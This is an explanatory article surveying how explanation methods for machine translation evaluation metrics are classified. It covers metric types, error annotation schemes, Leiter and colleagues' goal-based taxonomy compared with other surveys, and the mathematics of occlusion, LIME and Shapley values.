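# Taxonomies of explanation methods for evaluating NLP models

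## Evaluation metrics, explanations and the terms used to sort them

An evaluation metric is a program or model that scores the output of a language system, such as a translation or a summary. Most of the stronger metrics are now neural networks, and many return a score without an explanation. Researchers have borrowed explanation methods from the wider field of machine learning to understand these scores. Surveys have sorted those methods into taxonomies, some by how the methods work and others by what they are useful for.

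*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (Leiter et al., 2024) uses one short sentence to illustrate the problem. A system translates the English "Things became complicated" into German as "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert". The verb is wrong because *bekommen* looks like "become" but means "to get" or "to receive". The correct verb is *wurden*. A metric takes the source and the translation as input and gives a score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

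The metric may have lowered the score to 0.8 because of the wrong verb. It may instead have missed the error and given the sentence the score that any short sentence of common words gets. Or it may score almost every text near 0.8, a tendency that has misled people before. Leiter and colleagues recall a research team that distrusted BERTScore, a widely used metric, because it had scored a nonsensical text at 0.74. BERTScore's values usually fall within a narrow range, so 0.74 may well have been a poor score.

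### Two senses of "evaluating a model"

Evaluating a natural language processing (NLP) model can mean examining the model directly or examining the metric that scores its output. A researcher doing the first might ask which words lead a program to label a review as positive or negative. The German sentence is an example of the second. One model wrote *bekamen*, and the metric, which is also a model, gave the score of 0.8. The metric's behaviour is what needs explaining.

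The classification of explanation methods by their goals was developed for evaluation metrics. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) introduced it, and the 2024 paper revised it. It starts from the reasons someone might want a score explained, such as repairing the metric or checking it for bias. The methods themselves came from examining models directly. Researchers built LIME and SHAP for predictive models of any kind. Both tools alter parts of an input and record how the output changes. Checklists of test sentences and surrogate models (simple models that imitate complicated ones) also began outside translation.

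An explanation of a metric's score can be about the metric or about the translation, whereas an explanation of a review classifier's label is about the classifier. For example, a highlight on *bekamen* may show a developer that the metric reacted to the verb, and it may show a translator which word to fix. Leiter and colleagues deliberately include both kinds. They define a metric as explainable if it or a separate tool can provide an explanation that helps a particular group of people understand either how the metric reached its score or the score alone. They concede that an explanation of the output may reveal nothing about how the metric works. They reserve the word "interpretable" for models that a person can understand without such help, such as a small decision tree, and they find no leading metric in that class.

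### Kinds of metric

Many metrics compare a translation with a reference, usually a human translation of the same source. Others do quality estimation, scoring the translation using only the source text. The metric in the example does quality estimation, since its only inputs are the English source and the German translation. If there were a reference, it might read "Die Dinge wurden kompliziert".

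BLEU, the classic word-overlap metric, counts how many of the translation's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and it penalises translations that are too short. Here, three of the four words match, but only one of the three pairs of neighbouring words does. BLEU doesn't take meaning into account, so any other wrong word in place of the verb would give the same score.

BERTScore measures how similar words are instead of requiring exact matches. A pretrained language model turns each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding words (an embedding), and BERTScore pairs each word in the translation with the most similar word in the reference. *Bekamen* would probably be paired with *wurden* and receive partial credit.

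COMET is a trained regression metric. It computes a sentence vector for each of the source, the translation and the reference, then feeds these vectors to a network trained on human ratings from past competitions. COMET may therefore have learned to reproduce anything that influenced those ratings, including the raters' biases.

BARTScore uses BART, a text-generating model, to compute how probable one text is given another. It does this token by token, so an unexpected verb can lower the total score. Its developers associate the probability of the translation given the source with fluency and coherence, and probabilities in other directions with other qualities.

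The newest kind of metric is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted or further trained to score or compare texts. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) distinguish score-based evaluators, which return one number, from span-based ones, which look for concrete errors in the text. Some trained metrics do both. xCOMET, for instance, is trained on human error marks and predicts a sentence score along with error spans, the stretches of text it marks as wrong. The error spans from such a metric look like an explanation of its score.

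All but one of these kinds are well established in current practice. This can be checked at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where teams enter their metrics in a competition and the organisers compare the scores with human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) lists 48 systems in the score-prediction task. For the following year's task, WMT (2026) announced a shorter list of baselines that the organisers planned to run themselves.

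| Kind of metric | Examples at WMT in 2025 | Announced baselines for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Word or character overlap | BLEU, spBLEU, chrF | BLEU, spBLEU, chrF |
| Embedding matching | BERTScore, YiSi-1 | BERTScore, YiSi-1 |
| Trained regression | COMET-22, CometKiwi, MetricX-25 | COMET-22 |
| Generation probability | UvA-MT | none |
| LLM judge | GPT-4.1, Claude 4, DeepSeek-V3, GEMBA-v2 | GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 |

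BARTScore is on neither list, but the UvA-MT submission uses the same idea, taking the average likelihood of a translation under a Gemma model as the quality score. The 2025 field also included two unusual metrics under the name Sentinel, one of which scores a translation from the source sentence alone. The omission is deliberate, because if a metric does well without the translation, the test is too easy or rewards the wrong thing.

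BLEU is more than twenty years old, and Leiter and colleagues suspect that researchers have kept using it partly because they can see how it computes a score, which they cannot do with newer metrics. The line between metrics and quality estimation has also blurred. The WMT (2026) overview of the evaluation tasks treats a reference as an optional input, and the references that do exist come from corrected machine output or from automatic generation and selection.

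### How people mark errors

Judging a metric, or an explanation of its score, usually requires people to say what is wrong with a translation. Two annotation schemes dominate.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained annotators highlight each error and give it a category and a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context*, the 2021 study that adapted this framework to machine translation research, uses five standard top-level categories: accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale. Its severities are major, minor and neutral, the last for purely subjective opinions. The final score is calculated from these annotations. At WMT, a minor error generally carries a penalty of one point and a major error five. For a segment too garbled for annotators to identify individual errors, the study provides a single "non-translation" error with a penalty of 25. Another version of MQM, described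 on a guidance page titled *Preliminary Stage*, instead has a fourth severity, "severe", with a default multiplier of 25.

An MQM annotator would highlight *bekamen* in the German sentence, but could file the error under accuracy, because the verb has the wrong meaning, or under fluency, because *bekommen* normally needs an object and has none here. The severity is also debatable, since the verb is plainly wrong but a reader can guess what the sentence means. A major error carries five times the penalty of a minor one.

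*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) drops MQM's error categories, so translators and bilingual speakers without MQM training can do the annotation. Annotators mark each faulty stretch of the translation as minor or major, with a special tag for omissions, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. Marking the errors first is meant to prime the score.

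The scheme also avoids two problems with how MQM calculates scores. First, if a text and its translation appear twice in a row, the MQM penalty doubles although the translation is no worse. Second, one mistake can require several marks. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, a system translates "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data. The wrong verb leads to the wrong auxiliary, so the annotator marks both. Counting marks would penalize the mistake twice, whereas a person giving an overall score can treat it as one error.

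For *bekamen*, an Error Span Annotation record would hold one span, one severity and a score, perhaps 60, that isn't calculated from the span. Even when scores are calculated from spans, the weights are conventions. WMT (2026), for example, converts automatically predicted spans into scores by starting at 100 and subtracting 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one.

In 2025, WMT used Error Span Annotation for 14 of its 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two. In 2026 it moved to a newer form that Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) propose in *Contrastive ESA*. Annotators see several translations of the same document side by side, three at a time at WMT, and score each in steps of five, with a written description for each range. A score between 45 and 60, for instance, means that the translation conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision. Annotators still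 don't label error types. *In the Blind* (2026), which analyses the data from that year's evaluation, counts 561,481 error spans across 48 systems, all with an empty category field. Researchers would have to add the types before using this data to study whether metrics overlook wrong verbs more often than wrong terminology.

### Scope and access

Surveys sort explanations by how much they cover. A local explanation covers one output, such as a metric's score of 0.8 for one sentence, while a global explanation covers the model's general behaviour. A finding that the metric hardly reacts to wrong verbs would be global, and it would take many examples to establish. In their 2022 paper, Leiter and colleagues also note an intermediate type that explains a group of cases, which for a metric might be all the translations that have a wrong verb but still scored above 0.7.

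Explanation methods also differ in the access to the model they require. Model-agnostic methods, such as LIME and SHAP, use only inputs and outputs, so anyone who can submit a translation and see its score can use them. Model-specific methods require access to the model's internals or depend on its design. Some use gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input value. Others use attention weights, which determine how a transformer network mixes information from different words. BERTScore is a special case because it already computes similarities between words, and these can help explain the sentence score.

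The distinction matters in practice for LLM judges. In 2025, the WMT organisers obtained their judges' scores through the models' standard interfaces, which rarely give users access to gradients or attention. However, Leiter and colleagues point out that no level of access makes an explanation correct by itself.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Leiter and colleagues give two written explanations for a translation's score of 0.8. According to the first, the score is 0.8 because the system wrongly translated *became* as *bekamen* instead of *wurden*, but a reader can easily infer the meaning. According to the second, it is 0.8 because the words *Die Dinge* have eight letters.

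Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation agrees with human judgement, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what actually produced the output. Any translator would prefer a sensible explanation of a metric's score to one that attributes the score to word length, because the sensible one is more plausible. But reading the two explanations doesn't show which is more faithful. If the metric does work by word length, the second explanation is more faithful.

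Finding out requires running the metric again on edited translations. If replacing *Die Dinge* with *Die Sachen*, which also means "the things" but has nine letters, raises the score to 0.9, the letter count becomes a plausible explanation. If correcting the verb to *wurden* in the original translation leaves the score at 0.8, the first explanation becomes doubtful, however sensible it sounds. No serious metric counts the letters in a subject, but one could rely on sentence length or familiar words, and an explanation about verbs would hide that. This matters in practice because an LLM judge that is asked for its reasons will readily write something like the first explanation.

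Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Leiter and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever establish it completely, because that would require explaining a neural network's whole decision process in terms a person can follow. How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. A highlight on *bekamen* can help a translator find the mistake even if it doesn't reflect how the metric reached its score, but a developer trying to repair the metric could waste weeks following the same highlight.

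Researchers apply four families of explanation method to metrics, and each would treat the German sentence differently. Feature attribution gives every word a number for its influence on the 0.8, and *bekamen* might stand out from the other three words. Concept attribution explains the score through properties that people can name, and Leiter and colleagues imagine a generous 1 for fluency and 0.7 for adequacy, the preservation of meaning. A perturbation test replaces *bekamen* with *wurden* and checks whether the score rises as it should. A linear surrogate, a weighted sum fitted to imitate the metric across many translations, might attribute most of the 0.8 to shared vocabulary and very little to meaning.

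## How surveys match methods to goals

Which of these explanations is useful depends on the user's goal. Leiter and colleagues list four goals for explaining translation metrics and mark which of them each technique could serve. Other surveys of explanation methods in NLP cover many of the same techniques but sort them by other criteria, and they often differ on where a technique belongs.

### The four goals

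Leiter and colleagues started from general lists of reasons for explaining AI systems, which include broad aims such as trust and informativeness. They condensed these into four goals that correspond to how people use translation metrics.

To repair a metric, a developer needs to diagnose its faults. If the metric gives a translation a score that no human would give it, an explanation might show why, and the developer could then change the architecture or the training data. Diagnosis also includes checking the metric as a whole, for instance whether it scores translations worded like the reference higher than other correct translations.

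Expressiveness, also called accessibility, is the goal of helping people who can't do much with a score alone. Someone who doesn't speak German well learns little from a score of 0.8 but more from seeing the word *bekamen* marked. Explanations could also save experts time, and they might help researchers trust newer metrics enough to move on from BLEU.

Semi-automatic labelling would save annotators work, because marking individual wrong words by hand is slow and expensive. Many labelling platforms already propose labels that a person only has to check and correct, and explanations of a metric's scores might serve as such proposals.

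A final goal is to check a metric for social bias. For example, an explanation could show that a metric gives more weight to male names than to female names in the same sentence. A preference for the reference's wording is also a bias in the ordinary sense, but it falls under diagnosis, so the boundary between diagnosis and bias checking is partly a convention.

In 2024, Leiter and colleagues added an audience for each goal. Diagnosis matters most to metric developers. Expressiveness is for users, who may be translators, people checking their own translations, or developers choosing a metric for their translation system. Labelling is for developers who need data with marked errors and for people who correct translations. Bias concerns all of these groups, as well as regulators, managers and anyone who reads translations from a system trained or tested with the metric, even though these readers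 may never see a score.

### The 2022 table

The overview table in Leiter and colleagues' 2022 paper has nine rows, two of them for competitions. At Eval4NLP 2021, teams explained sentence scores by scoring every word, and the organisers compared the word scores with errors that people had marked. The two best entries also have their own rows. Rubino, Fujita and Marie built a model that produces word scores and a sentence score together. Treviso and colleagues trained ordinary sentence-level metrics and then tried several ways of extracting word scores from them, including attention weights and gradients.

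The other competition, SemEval 2015 and 2016, comes from the neighbouring field of semantic similarity. Teams matched phrases between two sentences, rated the strength of each match from 0 to 5 and named the relation. For the sentences "12 killed in bus accident in Pakistan" and "10 killed in road accident in NW Pakistan", the organisers matched "12" with "10" as similar and "in bus accident" with "in road accident" as a specification, and rated both matches 4. Magnolini, Feltracco and Magnini built the best system at the time.

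The remaining rows are BARTScore, adversarial attacks, and two studies that come up throughout the literature. In an adversarial attack, software searches for a small change to a translation that greatly changes its score. Kaster, Zhao and Eger fitted a weighted sum of four properties (meaning, syntax, word forms and shared words) to a metric's scores. Sai and colleagues wrote 34 templates for altering texts, for example by adding a negation, and compared the change in a metric's score with the change that people thought appropriate.

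| Work | Explanation type | Scope | Method | Access | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eval4NLP 2021 | – | – | Various | – | – |
| Rubino, Fujita and Marie | Feature importance | Local | Explainable by design | Specific | "A", labelling |
| Treviso and colleagues | Feature importance | Local | Various | Agnostic and specific | "A", labelling |
| SemEval 2015 and 2016 | – | – | Various | – | – |
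| Magnolini, Feltracco and Magnini | Chunk alignment | Local | Neural network | Specific | "A", expressiveness |
| BARTScore | Concept attribution | Local | Generation probability | Specific | Expressiveness |
| Adversarial attacks | Explanation by example | Local | Perturbations | Agnostic | Diagnosis, expressiveness |
| Kaster, Zhao and Eger | Explanation by simplification, concept attribution | Global | Linear regression | Agnostic | Diagnosis, expressiveness |
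| Sai and colleagues | Concept attribution | Global | Perturbations | Agnostic | Bias detection, diagnosis, expressiveness |

The original table uses letters for the goals. Its caption defines B, D, E and L, but not the A that appears in three rows. The A probably stands for accessibility, the other name for expressiveness (E). Leiter and colleagues write that Sai and colleagues' templates improve accessibility, and they mark that work with an E in the table. But the row for Magnolini, Feltracco and Magnini has both A and E, so this reading would list the same goal twice. Reading A as "automated", as in automated labelling, creates the same problem in the two rows that have both A and L. Perhaps the A is left over from a draft in which accessibility and expressiveness were separate goals.

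If A does mean accessibility, all seven rows that list goals include expressiveness. Three include diagnosis, two include labelling and one includes bias detection. In that case, expressiveness does not distinguish the techniques, since almost any information beyond a single number makes a score more expressive.

### Overlaps within the table

Kaster, Zhao and Eger's regression belongs to two types of explanation. It is an explanation by simplification because it approximates a complicated metric with a weighted sum, and it is concept attribution because the terms of the sum are properties that people can name. A technique can belong to both types because the first describes how the explanation is made and the second describes the terms it uses. LIME also fits a weighted sum, but its terms are the words of one sentence, so it is both a linear surrogate and a form of feature attribution.

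The templates of Sai and colleagues combine a concept with a perturbation. To find out how a metric handles negation (the concept), they negate a sentence (the perturbation) and look at the score. This approach can serve three goals, depending on the template. For example, dropping a phrase tests for a weakness, and changing a person's gender tests for a bias. However, the templates for translation only drop context, add context or negate, and the gender templates are for other tasks. The bias entry in the table therefore describes what the approach could do for translation metrics, not what Sai and colleagues had done.

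Adversarial attacks also work by perturbation, but the table classifies them as local explanations by example because the altered translation is itself the explanation. A reader sees two nearly identical sentences with very different scores. Yet Leiter and colleagues used attacks globally when they ran their own on 440 German–English translations and compared success rates across metrics. They also remark that the regression and the templates, which the table classifies as global, could explain individual sentences.

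An overview figure in the same paper gives a second, simpler classification, dividing explanations into error highlights, adversarial samples and disentanglement (splitting a score into components). The figure places negated and shortened sentences under adversarial samples, but the table lists the work of Sai and colleagues, who make these same edits, under concept attribution.

### The 2024 revision

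For the revised survey, Leiter and colleagues searched the literature more systematically. They started with 11 papers and used Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, to collect the papers that cite them and the papers that cite those. The search found 383 papers, and a keyword filter left 177. They read through these and kept 12 that dealt with explaining translation metrics. They then added newer papers and related work from other sources, and the survey describes 37 papers in total.

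About two thirds of the 37 thus came from outside the documented search. The survey also covers some areas only through examples. For metrics that report several qualities of a translation, it discusses a selection based on generation probabilities. The number of papers under a heading is therefore a poor guide to how much research exists on that topic.

The revised taxonomy has five types of explanation:

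- Quality aspects are separate scores for properties such as fluency. GPTScore, for instance, prompts a language model to make a text more grammatical and measures how probable the translation is as the answer.
- Feature importance is another name for feature attribution.
- Fine-grained errors are marks with a severity or an error type. GEMBA-MQM asks GPT-4 for such marks and calculates the score from them.
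- Perturbation robustness covers tests that alter a text and watch the score.
- Linguistic properties describe what a metric responds to in general. For translation, the only example is the regression by Kaster, Zhao and Eger.

The five types run roughly from explanations of single outputs to explanations of the whole metric. A second dimension is what a technique needs from the metric: outputs alone, gradients, attention weights, embeddings, or a special design. Only feature importance has examples at every level of access. Leiter and colleagues suggest this is because gradients, attention weights and embeddings often correspond one-to-one with input words, and because the competitions drew researchers to word-level explanations.

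Several of the 2022 categories disappeared. Explanation by simplification is no longer a separate type, and the work of Sai and colleagues is now classed under perturbation robustness instead of concept attribution. Phrase alignment and counterfactuals (altered inputs that show what would have changed the score) now appear only as ideas for future work. Some categories still overlap. For example, the regression is listed under quality aspects as well as linguistic properties, because its four component scores also exist for individual sentences.

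Leiter and colleagues also classify robustness and fairness tests as explanations, even if the researchers who developed them never used that term. Researchers may describe nearly identical experiments differently, as when some alter translations and observe the score to explain a metric, while others say they are testing its robustness.

### What the goals require

In the revision, Leiter and colleagues also say that diagnosis and bias checks need explanations that are faithful, at least to some extent, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation could lead a developer to believe that a broken metric works. Expressiveness and labelling don't strictly need faithfulness, but they do need accurate metric scores and explanations that translation experts find plausible.

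The German sentence illustrates the argument for this exemption. Suppose 0.8 is the right score and a translator agrees that *bekamen* keeps it from being higher. Then the explanation very likely describes correctly what is wrong with the translation, whether or not the verb is what lowered the metric's score.

This works for a single sentence if someone knows that both conditions hold. But researchers measure a metric's accuracy and the plausibility of its explanations as averages over a test set, so a person who knows no German can't tell whether both conditions hold for a particular sentence. A convincing explanation does the most harm when the score is wrong. Leiter and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that believable explanations could lead users to trust a weak metric, and they want the explanations benchmarked against those of experts. The danger is smaller in labelling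 because a competent annotator checks every proposed mark, though the annotator might still accept a wrong mark if it is persuasive.

With this rule in place, their verdicts on the five types come out as follows.

| Explanation type | Diagnosis | Expressiveness | Labelling | Social bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality aspects | Limited | Suitable | Suitable | Not with current approaches |
| Feature importance | Limited | Suitable | Suitable | Not tried |
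| Fine-grained errors | Limited | Suitable | Suitable | Not with current approaches |
| Perturbation robustness | Most suitable use | Not listed | Not listed | One study |
| Linguistic properties | Suitable | For single sentences | Not at word level | Possible with added bias measures |

For diagnosis, the main change from 2022 is the demand for faithfulness. Three types are of limited use because nobody had tested whether their explanations were faithful to the metrics. The survey describes one partial exception, in which Rei and colleagues (2023) used word-level explanations to examine whether their metrics overlook certain critical errors, but acknowledged that they had not tested faithfulness for their own architecture. In 2022, Leiter and a different group of co-authors had instead combined word-importance scores with the sentence score, which could improve a metric without anyone looking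 at an explanation.

Leiter and colleagues consider perturbation tests faithful to some degree within the domains tested, because the tests record what the metric does. They still recommend a large and general sample for each property. A metric that reacts properly to twenty negated sentences might fail on others. Perturbation tests also find only the faults that someone defined in advance.

In 2022 expressiveness was listed as a goal of every technique, but in 2024 it is not listed for perturbation tests. This change seems right, since a user who wants to know what is wrong with one translation gains little from learning that the metric is generally poor at numbers. Knowing this may help them decide whether to use the metric at all, which the survey mentions as a use of perturbation tests.

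By contrast, the range of methods considered suitable for labelling grew. Only the two word-level competition entries served this goal in 2022, whereas three of the five types could do so in 2024. The goal also expanded to include post-editing, in which a translator corrects machine output with the suspicious words already marked. But Leiter and colleagues knew of no work that had used explainers of metrics for labelling.

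They found only one study on social bias. Tianxiang Sun and colleagues (2022) used a perturbation test to check whether a metric gave equal scores to paired sentences with opposite social stereotypes when comparing each with a neutral reference. The goal, as originally described, was for someone to read an explanation and notice that the metric gave too much weight to a name or a gender, but no researcher in the survey had found a bias in a metric that way.

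### What other surveys sort on

Leiter and colleagues mark goals for each technique, which is unusual. Most surveys first define what counts as an explanation, then sort techniques by properties of the explanation or the method.

Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, take the position of an end user who wants to know how a model reached its result. They classify 50 papers by whether the explanation is local or global, and by whether it is produced as part of the prediction (self-explaining) or requires an extra step afterwards (post-hoc). Of these papers, 46 give local explanations, partly because the survey excludes work on understanding a model's behaviour in general. Within these categories they identify five techniques, the most common being feature importance with 29 papers, followed by surrogate models with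 8.

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) similarly limits its scope. It separates what a model knows from why it makes a prediction, and covers only methods for the second question. A model may encode the grammar of a sentence without using it for the task. The survey groups challenge sets and adversarial attacks with methods for finding out what a model knows, so it excludes much of what the 2024 revision calls perturbation robustness. But it includes counterfactual interventions, which also change something and observe the effect. A test that negates a sentence could fall into either group, depending on whether the researcher describes it as probing the metric's grasp of negation or as finding the cause of a score.

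Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, include a method only if its inventors presented it as explainable AI, which excludes checklists of the kind that inspired Sai and colleagues. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, accept any approach that extracts insights into a mechanism of an NLP system. They divide perturbation tests among three of their seven groups, placing single-word perturbations under feature attribution, adversarial attacks under counterfactuals, and test suites under diagnostic sets.

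Surveys also differ in how they classify LIME. Danilevsky and colleagues call it a surrogate model because it trains a simple model to imitate the original. Calderon and Reichart treat surrogates as a subtype of feature attribution, which puts LIME under feature attribution. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) places it under "input features" because readers see a set of highlighted words. All three classifications are valid, since LIME fits a surrogate and uses it to assign numbers to words, and each survey classifies it by a different step.

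Madsen and colleagues sort explanation methods by how they communicate the explanation to the reader, from concrete forms such as highlighted words to abstract ones such as general rules. The 2024 revision takes its layout from their overview table. Madsen and colleagues also add "class explanations" between local and global ones. These summarise what a model associates with one output label. They place concepts in this category, since a film's genre, for instance, might help to explain the label "positive". The category suits a review classifier, but a translation metric returns a number and has no classes. To use attack software built for classifiers, Leiter and colleagues first had to divide each metric's scores into three bands.

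Lyu and colleagues criticise taxonomies that mix several properties in one list, such as "example-based", "local" and "global", because an explanation that shows an example can also be local. They make the same criticism of the term "saliency methods", which researchers often reserve for gradient-based techniques even though all five of the survey's families include methods that produce importance scores for words. They instead record separately when the explanation is made, what access to the model it needs, what it covers, what units it uses and what form it takes. They leave out the audience because it depends on the task and on how the method is used in each case.

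That omission is a problem for any table of goals. If the same method can serve different people for different purposes, a goal can't be a fixed property of the method, as needing gradients is. Calderon and Reichart start from purposes and distinguish four perspectives on why people want explanations: building better models, supporting businesses and their users, advancing science, and protecting society. Two of these resemble the goals of diagnosis and bias detection. The business perspective includes user trust, so it overlaps with expressiveness, but labelling has no obvious counterpart. Calderon and Reichart acknowledge that their perspectives also overlap with each other, since making a model fairer may also make it better.

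Calderon and Reichart also counted which explanation methods researchers use. They selected about 2,000 papers from more than 14,000 with the help of a language model, which then labelled each paper by method. Researchers outside NLP rarely explained internal components of models. They favoured popular tools such as SHAP and LIME, and Calderon and Reichart attribute this preference to easy-to-use software. If that is correct, researchers may choose a method as much for convenience as for their goal.

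Balkır and colleagues searched a large archive of NLP papers for work that cited well-known explanation methods and mentioned fairness or bias. Many papers named bias as a motivation, but only a handful used an explanation method to investigate it. All of those used feature attribution, and all but one applied it to only a few examples. Nearly every study Balkır and colleagues discuss, including some from outside the search, concerned hate speech detection. One obstacle to finding bias is that a local explanation covers only the example a user has chosen. Someone who doesn't already suspect a bias against certain names has no reason to choose sentences containing them.

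*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a more recent survey that focuses on large language models, sorts explanation methods by the architecture of the model: encoders, which read a text as a whole; decoders, which generate it word by word; and combinations of the two. This scheme would separate BERTScore from BARTScore, and both from most LLM judges. It would help a developer find a technique that runs on a given metric, but would be of little help in working out what the technique is good for.

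In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) sorts explanations by form into highlights, free-text explanations and chains of reasoning. Some highlights link pairs of words across two parts of an input. For a translation metric, such a highlight could link *became* to *bekamen*, a correspondence that Leiter and colleagues (2024) found missing from word-level explanations. Sun judges explanations by faithfulness, plausibility and utility, where utility is whether an explanation helps someone achieve their goal.

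| Survey | Sorts on | Main categories | Treatment of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danilevsky and colleagues | Scope and timing, then technique | Local or global; self-explaining or post-hoc; five techniques | One purpose: an end user understanding a result |
| Madsen and colleagues | Form of communication and information used | Local, class and global explanations | General motives such as ethics, safety and accountability |
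| Lyu and colleagues | Mechanism, with other properties recorded separately | Similarity, internal structures, backpropagation, counterfactual intervention, self-explanatory models | Left out of the comparison |
| Balkır and colleagues | Scope and timing | Local or global; self-explaining or post-hoc | Fairness only |
| Leiter and colleagues (2024) | Explanation type and model access | Five types, five levels of access | Four goals, judged for each type |
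| Calderon and Reichart | Purpose, then seven groups of methods | Feature attribution, probing, mechanistic interpretability, diagnostic sets, counterfactuals, natural language, self-explaining models | Four perspectives, each with its stakeholders |
| Palikhe and colleagues | Model architecture | Encoder-only, decoder-only, encoder-decoder | Not a criterion |
| Sun (thesis) | Form of explanation | Highlights, free text, chains of reasoning | Utility as a measure of quality |

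### Methods that are hard to call local or global

Nearly all these surveys divide methods into local and global, but this division is less reliable than it seems. In a workshop paper, *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2021) examined ten taxonomies and found every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and four of the six received conflicting classifications. One of the four was LIME, which most of the surveys that covered it called local and one called both local and global.

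Some methods seem to fit neither the local nor the global category. Concept activation methods learn from many examples how a model represents a concept, then use that to explain single examples. Contrastive methods explain one example by comparing it with another. A challenge set contains many individual tests, and it isn't obvious whether the results explain those cases or the model. Palikhe and colleagues later had similar difficulty classifying edge probing, which trains small classifiers on a model's internal states, and listed it as both local and global.

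Søgaard classifies methods by what they need rather than by what their output describes. He defines a method as global if it fits parameters to a sample of data, and local otherwise. Concept activation then becomes global, while contrastive methods and challenge sets become local. Any local method can still describe a model in general when applied to a representative sample and the results are added up.

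For the works in the 2022 table, this definition would keep the regression of Kaster, Zhao and Eger as global, since it fits weights to many translations. The templates of Sai and colleagues would become local, because they fit nothing. LIME is a hard case because it fits a linear model, but only to altered copies of one input. Søgaard counts it as local.

He also objects to the label "post-hoc" because it means after the prediction for a method that explains one prediction, but after training for a method that explains the whole model. In 2024 Leiter and colleagues distinguished understanding decisions from understanding models. This makes the intention clearer, but it doesn't settle where to put a test that can do both, such as a template that can be applied to one sentence or to a thousand.

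### How far the goal assignments can be trusted

Anyone can check in the code whether a technique needs gradients, but a claim that it serves diagnosis is a prediction about what will happen when a developer uses it. The caption of the 2022 table is worded cautiously, giving the goals that each technique "can" address. Most of the verdicts from 2024 are also phrased as possibilities.

The surveyors made these assignments by reading papers and using their judgement. To make labels consistent in other surveys, Danilevsky and colleagues had at least two reviewers analyse every paper, and Calderon and Reichart compared their language model's labels with those of human experts and found over 90 percent agreement. Leiter and colleagues describe no such check for the goals. Even with one, agreement among readers would show only that a technique looks suitable to several people.

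Better evidence would have to come from using the explanations. A diagnosis should lead to a real fault in the metric, and proposed labels should make annotators faster without making them less accurate. Leiter and colleagues acknowledge that, as of 2024, studies of translation metrics had hardly examined whether explanations help their audience. In a small experiment at the 2023 Eval4NLP competition, most of the written explanations that teams generated with language models did not help. Each assignment of a method to a goal therefore needs its own evidence, and some had none. The 2022 labelling entries, for example, were not based on any study in which people labelled data with the help of a metric's explanations.

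## Mathematical results: what the methods share and what they cannot show

Part of that evidence is mathematical. An attribution method is a formula, and the formula limits what we can learn from the result, whether the model is a review classifier or a translation metric. The common methods are closely related, and some can't, in general, answer the questions developers use them for.

### Methods that remove words

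Many attribution methods for text run the metric on incomplete versions of a translation. Let D be all the words in the translation, S any subset of them, and u(S) the metric's score when only the words in S are kept. For the full German sentence, u(D) = 0.8.

Leave-one-out deletion, or occlusion, is the simplest. It removes one word i, runs the metric again and records the difference:

aᵢ = u(D) − u(D without i)

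A four-word sentence takes five runs, one for the full sentence and one with each word deleted. A positive number means that the sentence scores higher with the word than without it, but the word may still be wrong. For example, deleting the wrong verb *bekamen* from "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert" leaves "Die Dinge kompliziert", which has no verb. The score may well fall, which would give *bekamen* a positive number.

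LIME removes several words at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for text as follows:

1. Write the sentence as a row of ones, one for each word. A zero means that the word is missing.
2. Make many altered copies. For each copy, pick at random how many words to keep, then which ones.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−distance²/σ²), so that copies close to the original count for more. The user sets σ, which controls how quickly the weight falls.
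5. Fit a weighted sum b₀ + Σbᵢ to the model's outputs, adding bᵢ for each word present, so that the weighted squared error is as small as possible. Only a fixed number of words may have a bᵢ other than zero.

The numbers bᵢ are the explanation. Surveys call LIME a linear surrogate and a feature attribution method, and steps 2 and 3 also make it a perturbation method.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this design can miss things. For example, they note that no list of present and absent image patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Similarly, a list of present and absent words can't show that a metric reacts to word order. The model may also be too irregular for any weighted sum to imitate, even close to the original sentence. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the altered copies and reporting the result to the user.

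Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the score changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of those changes:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ u(S with i) − u(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i, and d is the number of words. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i.

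Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on Shapley values. They consider all explanations that are sums with one number per feature, including LIME's, and require three properties. The numbers plus a starting value must equal the model's output, and a missing feature must receive zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its number must not fall. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three properties. The proof requires a definition of the model's output when a feature is missing, and they leave several options open for that definition.

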